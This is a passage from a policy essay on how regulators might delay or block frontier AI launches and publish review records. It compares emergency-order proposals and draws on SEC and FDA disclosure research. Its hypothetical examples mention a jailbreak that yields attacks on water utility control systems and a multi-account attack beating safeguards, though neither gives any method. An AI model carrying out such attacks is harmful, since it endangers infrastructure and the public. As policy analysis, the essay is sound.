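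**The developer may launch on schedule unless the regulator issues an order with written reasons.** An overloaded regulator can't block a model just by falling behind, and a court can review a deliberate decision to block one. The weakness is that someone must notice a problem and act in time. How well this approach works also depends heavily on what the regulator has to prove, as two recent proposals for emergency orders show.

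### Emergency orders in practice

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes giving a similar power to named senior officials, but involving a court much sooner.

Suppose a reviewer discovers that a simple trick makes a model write working attacks on the control systems of water utilities, four days before its launch. The government decides to issue an order immediately:

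| Day | FRONTIER Act | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provisional order takes effect | Order takes effect |
| 3 | Congressional committees must have a copy | Order lapses unless the government has asked a court to extend it |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing | Order stays in force until the court rules or a fixed period runs out |
| 40 | Secretary must have decided, if the developer asked on day 10 | Same |
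| 45 | Provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it | Same |
| 135 | Final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it | Not specified |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but may skip these steps if the danger is too urgent to wait. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. However, the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, also conducts the hearing.

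A developer can't challenge the provisional order in court until it becomes final, except by arguing that the law is unconstitutional. If the order lapses after 45 days, a judge might never examine the evidence. The controls that kept two Anthropic models offline for nineteen days in June 2026 would have fit within that period. Under the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the government would have had to go to court within three days and provide "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm.

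The bill's orders are better in other respects. They must describe what would end the suspension and, if the developer could fix the problem, how to fix it. The Secretary has 14 days to answer a request to lift an order. Unless an order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid it by distilling a smaller copy. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years. If launching a month early were worth $100 million, as in the earlier example about lying in a filing, the maximum fines for 30 days would be $300 million.

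The bill also prohibits the government, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a model when an imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason. This would stop officials from using export controls to avoid the hearing in those cases. But an administration that said it was worried about espionage could probably still use them.

Neither proposal's emergency power suits an ordinary disagreement at the end of a review. Suppose the staff ask whether testers tried to spread an attack over several accounts, and the developer replies that its safeguards are "robust". A bad answer like this isn't evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act has no waiting period before launch, so the developer could release the model the same day.

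A statute could fill this gap by allowing a short hold. If a developer hadn't answered an important comment or run a required test, the regulator could delay the launch once, for up to ten working days. The regulator would have to name what was missing, and the developer could appeal to an official who hadn't worked on the review. After the hold, the launch would go ahead unless the government could justify an emergency order. This would be a much smaller power than written clearance, but it would give developers a good reason to answer the comments.

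### Objections to a power to block

Delay is the most obvious drawback. A month can matter a great deal to a developer whose competitor is about to launch, and the public has to wait for useful products. Fixed limits and early drafts reduce the problem, and the hold adds at most two weeks, but delay can still hurt developers, particularly a small one that needs revenue from its first model.

Favoritism is harder to prevent. An official could delay one company's model and let its rival's through, or a well-connected developer could persuade reviewers to drop their questions. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

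The best protection is to require a written reason for every hold and order, and to record every contact between the developer and senior officials. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to publish final orders, but not provisional ones. A provisional order could therefore block a company's launch without the public learning the government's reasons. The Secretary should have to publish provisional orders too, with redactions where necessary.

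### Prior restraint

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, stopping speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterward. A developer could argue that releasing a model, or at least publishing its weights, is speech, and that a government review that can block the release is a form of censorship.

The argument has some support. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that requiring a license to export encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the court ruled again. However, programmers read and write source code to communicate ideas, and nobody reads a model's weights that way. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The Supreme Court hasn't decided how the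 First Amendment applies to releasing a model.

A cautious legislator should assume that the rule from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) might apply. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required a license before anyone could show a film. The Court said that for such a law to survive, the censor must either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time. The censor must also bear the burden of proof there, and the court must decide promptly.

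The three-day limit from Americans for Responsible Innovation follows this pattern closely. Written clearance is the most open to challenge, particularly if the regulator has no deadline. The FRONTIER Act falls in between because it sets time limits and puts the burden on the Secretary at the hearing, but more than six weeks can pass before a judge is involved. The developer would also have to be the one to sue, and the judge could then overturn a final order only on specific grounds, such as the order being arbitrary or unlawful.

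A short hold for missing answers would be easier to defend in court than an order based on what a model might output. The hold would depend on whether the developer had completed its filing, and would end automatically after ten working days. A court could still object to the duty to file before launch, so the law should state that its reporting duties survive if a court strikes down the hold.

### Foreign competition

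If American developers have to wait and foreign ones don't, customers may switch to foreign models, and the government will know less about the systems people are using. A law can reduce this problem by covering every developer that does business in the United States, as the FRONTIER Act does, but it can't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights on a foreign website.

A review before launch needn't slow research much, because the developer could keep using the model internally. It would mainly delay sales, which still matters because sales pay for research. But an eight-week review that begins when employees first use the model may end before the developer is ready to sell it.

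### Objections to having no such power

If a regulator couldn't delay a launch, developers could ignore its questions. Answering one might require an expensive test or reveal a problem that was awkward to fix, so the developers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason not to answer. Careless companies could then launch on schedule without doing the extra work that careful ones took on.

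Publicity is one possible substitute. If the regulator later published its unanswered questions, customers might ask about them, and a publicly traded developer would have more to explain to its shareholders. The government could also refuse to buy models whose developers hadn't completed the review. These measures would probably influence large companies that sell to banks and federal agencies, but they would have less effect on a developer that gave its model away or didn't care about its reputation.

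They would also work only after launch, which may be acceptable when the developer can still add a safeguard or withdraw access. The case for making developers wait is therefore strongest for open-weight models, which they can't recall. The free-speech objection is also strongest for these models, because publishing weights is the kind of release most like publishing a document. A fixed waiting period for every open-weight frontier model, long enough for one full round of comments, would be easier to defend than a license. If the staff found a serious danger during that period, the government could ask a court for an order before the first download.

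## Publishing the record after launch

An AI law could copy the SEC's confidential review without the later release of drafts and letters, and developers would probably prefer that. Research on IPOs, annual reports and medicines gives some idea of what secrecy and publication each contribute.

### What temporary secrecy did for IPOs

Besides allowing confidential filing, the JOBS Act let smaller companies meet large investors early and disclose less. Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015), in *The JOBS Act and IPO volume*, estimated that the act led to 21 more IPOs a year, a 25% increase. They credited confidential filing and the early meetings rather than the lighter disclosure rules, because the mix of companies going public shifted toward those with the most to lose if rivals read their plans, such as research-heavy companies.

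They called these results preliminary. Three-quarters of the extra IPOs were in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, where share prices were booming, and they couldn't explain why technology companies, which also have secrets, didn't respond. Hanley adds in *Economics of Primary Markets* that IPO numbers later fell despite a strong stock market.

Cheng (2015), in *Going Public Privately*, separated the effect of confidential filing from that of the act's other changes by comparing two groups. Small American companies already had lighter disclosure rules, so the act gave them only confidential filing. Larger foreign companies could already file confidentially and gained only the lighter rules. Compared with other countries, completed IPOs rose by 54% among the small American companies, while the lighter rules had no effect among the larger foreign ones. The 54% rise is surprisingly large, and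 the biotech boom may explain some of it. Cheng also found that companies were 56% more likely to complete an IPO once they had filed publicly. Part of that increase may arise because companies that give up during the private stage never file publicly and so no longer count as failures.

Secrecy may also have cost the companies money. *The JOBS Act and Information Uncertainty in IPO Firms* (Barth, Landsman and Taylor, 2017) compared companies that used the act with similar ones that went public before it. Underpricing was higher under the act by about $10 million for the average company, or 7% of the money it raised. Companies that filed confidentially had more underpricing, and so did those that left out details of executives' pay. Cheng also linked confidential filing to underpricing.

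One likely reason is that investors had less time to read the registration statement. *Does Reducing Disclosure Mean Fewer Pre-IPO Lawsuits?* (Esmer, Ozel and Sridharan, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) reports that before the act, the statement was public for about five months before the IPO. Under the act, a company could wait to publish it until 21 days before its roadshow. But companies chose whether to file confidentially, and a company with secret research is hard to value whether or not it does.

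Esmer and colleagues also found that confidential filing had a benefit Congress hadn't planned. Between filing and IPO, companies that filed publicly faced 25% more lawsuits from people other than shareholders than in an earlier comparison period, while confidential filers saw no significant increase. Most of the extra lawsuits had no merit, and some may have come from rivals who hoped to disrupt the IPO. A competing AI developer could use a published draft in the same way, which is a good reason to keep drafts private until launch.

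An AI regulator shouldn't expect secrecy to produce more filings, because developers would have to file anyway. But companies valued secrecy even though they knew it would end, which suggests developers could get much of the benefit of confidential review even if the record is later published.

### What happened when the SEC released its letters

Until 2004 the SEC didn't publish its comment letters, though people could request them under FOIA. Duro, Heese and Ormazabal obtained old letters that way for *The Effect of Enforcement Transparency*, which they summarized on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The study compared private reviews of annual reports with later, public ones. It measured how strongly a company's share price responded to its earnings announcements in the year before and the year after each review began. A stronger response suggests that investors find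 the numbers more informative.

After public reviews, the share price response to news grew by about 10%, so good news that used to raise the price by 2% would now raise it by about 2.2%. The study found no substantive change after private reviews. Companies also relied less on optimistic accounting estimates after public reviews and were less likely to have to correct their accounts later.

The effect was stronger at companies with large, committed investors, who have the skill to read a letter and the power to complain. An AI regulator's letters would need similar readers. These might include banks and insurers that buy AI models, outside safety researchers, and the shareholders of Anthropic and SpaceX, which both went public in 2026.

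Publication also seems to have changed how the SEC's staff review filings. Guo and Tian studied records of which documents the staff opened on EDGAR. In Duke University's *Regulatory Transparency and Regulators’ Effort* (2024), they report that after publication began, staff opened more filings, read a larger share of the documents in each, and finished sooner. Hutton, Shu and Zheng found that the SEC sent more, and better-targeted, letters to companies with questionable accounting, according to Boston College's *Greater SEC transparency leads to better enforcement and worthier shareholder suits* (2021).

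Publication may not explain all of the improvement. In 2002, after several accounting scandals, Congress tightened the rules for companies and introduced the three-year limit between SEC reviews. These changes took effect around the same time as the new policy on letters, so a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate their effects.

Even so, if the result for private reviews carries over to AI, a regulator whose letters stay secret might change little. An AI regulator that could delay a launch would have a way to get proper answers that reviewers of annual reports lack, but that power would end on launch day. If the record were going to be published, the developer would know from the start that customers and critics would read its replies.

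### What secrecy allowed in medicine

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a letter explaining why. For years it usually kept these letters confidential, so the public had to rely on the company's announcement. In a 2015 study in the medical journal BMJ, *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, FDA researchers compared 61 of these letters, from 2008 to 2013, with what the companies had announced.

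The letters gave 687 reasons for refusal, and companies' press releases mentioned 93 of them, or 14%, according to RAPS's *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency*. The FDA asked for a new clinical trial in 32 letters, but only 59% of the related press releases mentioned this, according to Fierce Biotech's *Turns out drugmakers don't tell the whole truth about FDA rejections*. Peter Lurie, who led the study, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) that what the companies did say was typically accurate, so they misled people mostly by leaving things out.

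*Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015) objected that the study offered many statistics and little context. A count like this does give a labeling problem the same weight as a dangerous side effect. But companies mentioned only 22 of 150 safety concerns and 30 of 191 concerns about whether the drug worked, so they left out more than trivial points.

Companies disclosed even less when the FDA refused to begin a review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) found in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* that companies announced 16 of 103 such refusals and 5% of the FDA's reasons.

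A system card could mislead in the same way as these press releases. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was already somewhat misleading in this way, because it left out how close the company's estimate was to its threshold. The consequences could be worse for AI, because a model may launch with the reviewers' questions unanswered, while a refused drug stays off the market.

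### The FDA's attempt to publish

In July 2025 the FDA released about 200 refusal letters. That September it posted 89 more, for pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to publish new ones promptly. It said it would remove trade secrets and personal information but keep company names. *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), by lawyers at Debevoise, advises companies to assume that the public will see every letter and to write their announcements accordingly. If companies follow that advice, publication will improve their announcements before anyone compares them with the letters.

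But the policy has been unstable. In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned for changes, and the FDA stopped publishing the letters. It released 14 more rejection letters in July, days after confirming the pause, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026). On October 2 it recommitted to openness in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). By November 12 it appeared to have paused publication again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

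The lawyer Eva Temkin argued in June that publishing letters about unapproved drugs violates the FDA's own regulations, according to RAPS. BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) reported that the administration planned a new rule to supply the missing legal basis. An AI statute should therefore require publication from the start. A regulator that promised secrecy and later published the record would face the same legal objections, and developers would have good reason to feel cheated.

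### What an AI record could show

The published record should include the final filing without its hazardous details, the staff's comments, the developer's replies, and a list of everything removed. Some discussions will happen by phone, particularly if developers know their letters will become public, so the record should also include a short note of any call that settled a comment.

Suppose a system card states that testers found no serious jailbreak. The published letter shows that the staff asked whether anyone had spread an attack over several accounts. In its reply, the developer admits that nobody had, runs the test, and reports that testers built a working attack in 2 of 50 attempts. It then adds a safeguard that detects linked accounts. The list of redactions might look like this:

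| What is missing | Reason | Who requested the cut | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pages on how testers divided the attack | Would help attackers | Regulator | After a confirmed fix, or in one year |
| One line on the computing power used | Trade secret | Developer | In one year |

The published record would show that the card's claim was true but incomplete, and that the review had led to a new safeguard. It would also reveal to attackers that this kind of attack once worked, but not how to carry it out.

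The regulator could publish more or less than this:

| Form | What appears | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Entire filing and all letters | Anyone can check the review | Helps attackers and rivals |
| Partial | Same documents with cuts and a list of reasons | Readers can compare most public claims with the evidence | Cuts may be excessive or careless |
| Aggregate | Yearly totals and common questions | Cheap and fairly safe | Readers can't tell which developer gave a bad answer |

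A filing that contains working attacks cannot be published in full. Publishing only aggregate results gives up most of what made the SEC's letters useful, because an average gives customers no grounds to complain to a particular developer. Outsiders learn little, for example, from CAISI's announcement that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. They learn even less from the White House's testing framework, which is unpublished.

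The best default is partial publication, plus a yearly report that shows the public how many comments led to new tests or safeguards. The developer could publish the edited filing on launch day, and the letters could follow within 20 working days. The SEC treats that period as a minimum, but an AI law should make it the maximum. Developers replace their models so often that letters published six months late might describe a model few people still use.

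### Who should decide what to cut

Developers know best which details their rivals could use, but they also have the most reason to withhold information. From September 2025, the FDA decided on redactions without consulting the company, according to FDA Law Blog's *CRL Release Update* (2026). In the April petition, the unnamed company asked for notice before publication and ten days to object, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*. That request is reasonable, because nobody can take back a trade secret after publication.

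An AI law could use a similar procedure but treat the two main reasons for secrecy differently. A developer that wanted to remove a trade secret would have to explain how a competitor could use it. For details that might help an attacker, the regulator's specialists should decide what to withhold, even if the developer was willing to publish them. If the developer and the regulator disagreed about a passage, an official outside the review team would rule on it within ten working days, and the developer could then go to court. The regulator should publish everything else in the meantime, so that a dispute over one paragraph doesn't delay the whole record.

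Officials will probably redact too much, because they will be blamed for releasing a dangerous sentence, while hardly anyone will notice an unnecessary redaction. They might also want to hide a comment that shows they misunderstood the evidence. Each year, an inspector general could check a sample of the redacted passages against the stated reasons for redacting them. Every redaction should also have a review date.

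Publishing the record takes staff. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wrote that the obstacle to publishing refusal letters had been the work of redacting them, not objections from industry. An AI regulator with perhaps 30 filings a year would have an easier job, particularly if developers put hazardous details in a separate annex from the start.

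### Models that never launch

A company that abandons its IPO during confidential review never has to publish its draft. If it withdrew because it couldn't answer the SEC's questions, investors may never find out. That does little harm while the company sells no shares to the public, though its private investors might have wanted to know.

An AI model can still be dangerous after its developer withdraws the filing, because the developer may keep it for internal use, use it to train a successor, or release it abroad. Withdrawal should therefore end the review only if the developer stops using the model. Otherwise, the review staff should be able to keep asking questions, and any later filing for a model trained on the first model's outputs should include the letters from the earlier review.

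Publication is harder to get right when a developer withdraws a model. Other developers could learn from the failed model, and the public has an interest in knowing that a company built something it couldn't show to be safe. But if withdrawal led to immediate bad publicity, a developer might decide to launch and argue about the evidence afterward, which would be much worse than keeping the record secret for a few months.

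Health Canada offers a partial model. It reports when companies withdraw applications for new drugs, including 11 cases between December 2015 and the end of 2022 in which it had found deficiencies in the data. But it generally gave few or no details, according to *New drug submissions in Canada*. An AI regulator could wait a year and then publish a short notice naming the developer, the general risk and the questions still open. If the staff find a danger that other models might share, they should warn those models' developers in confidence right away.
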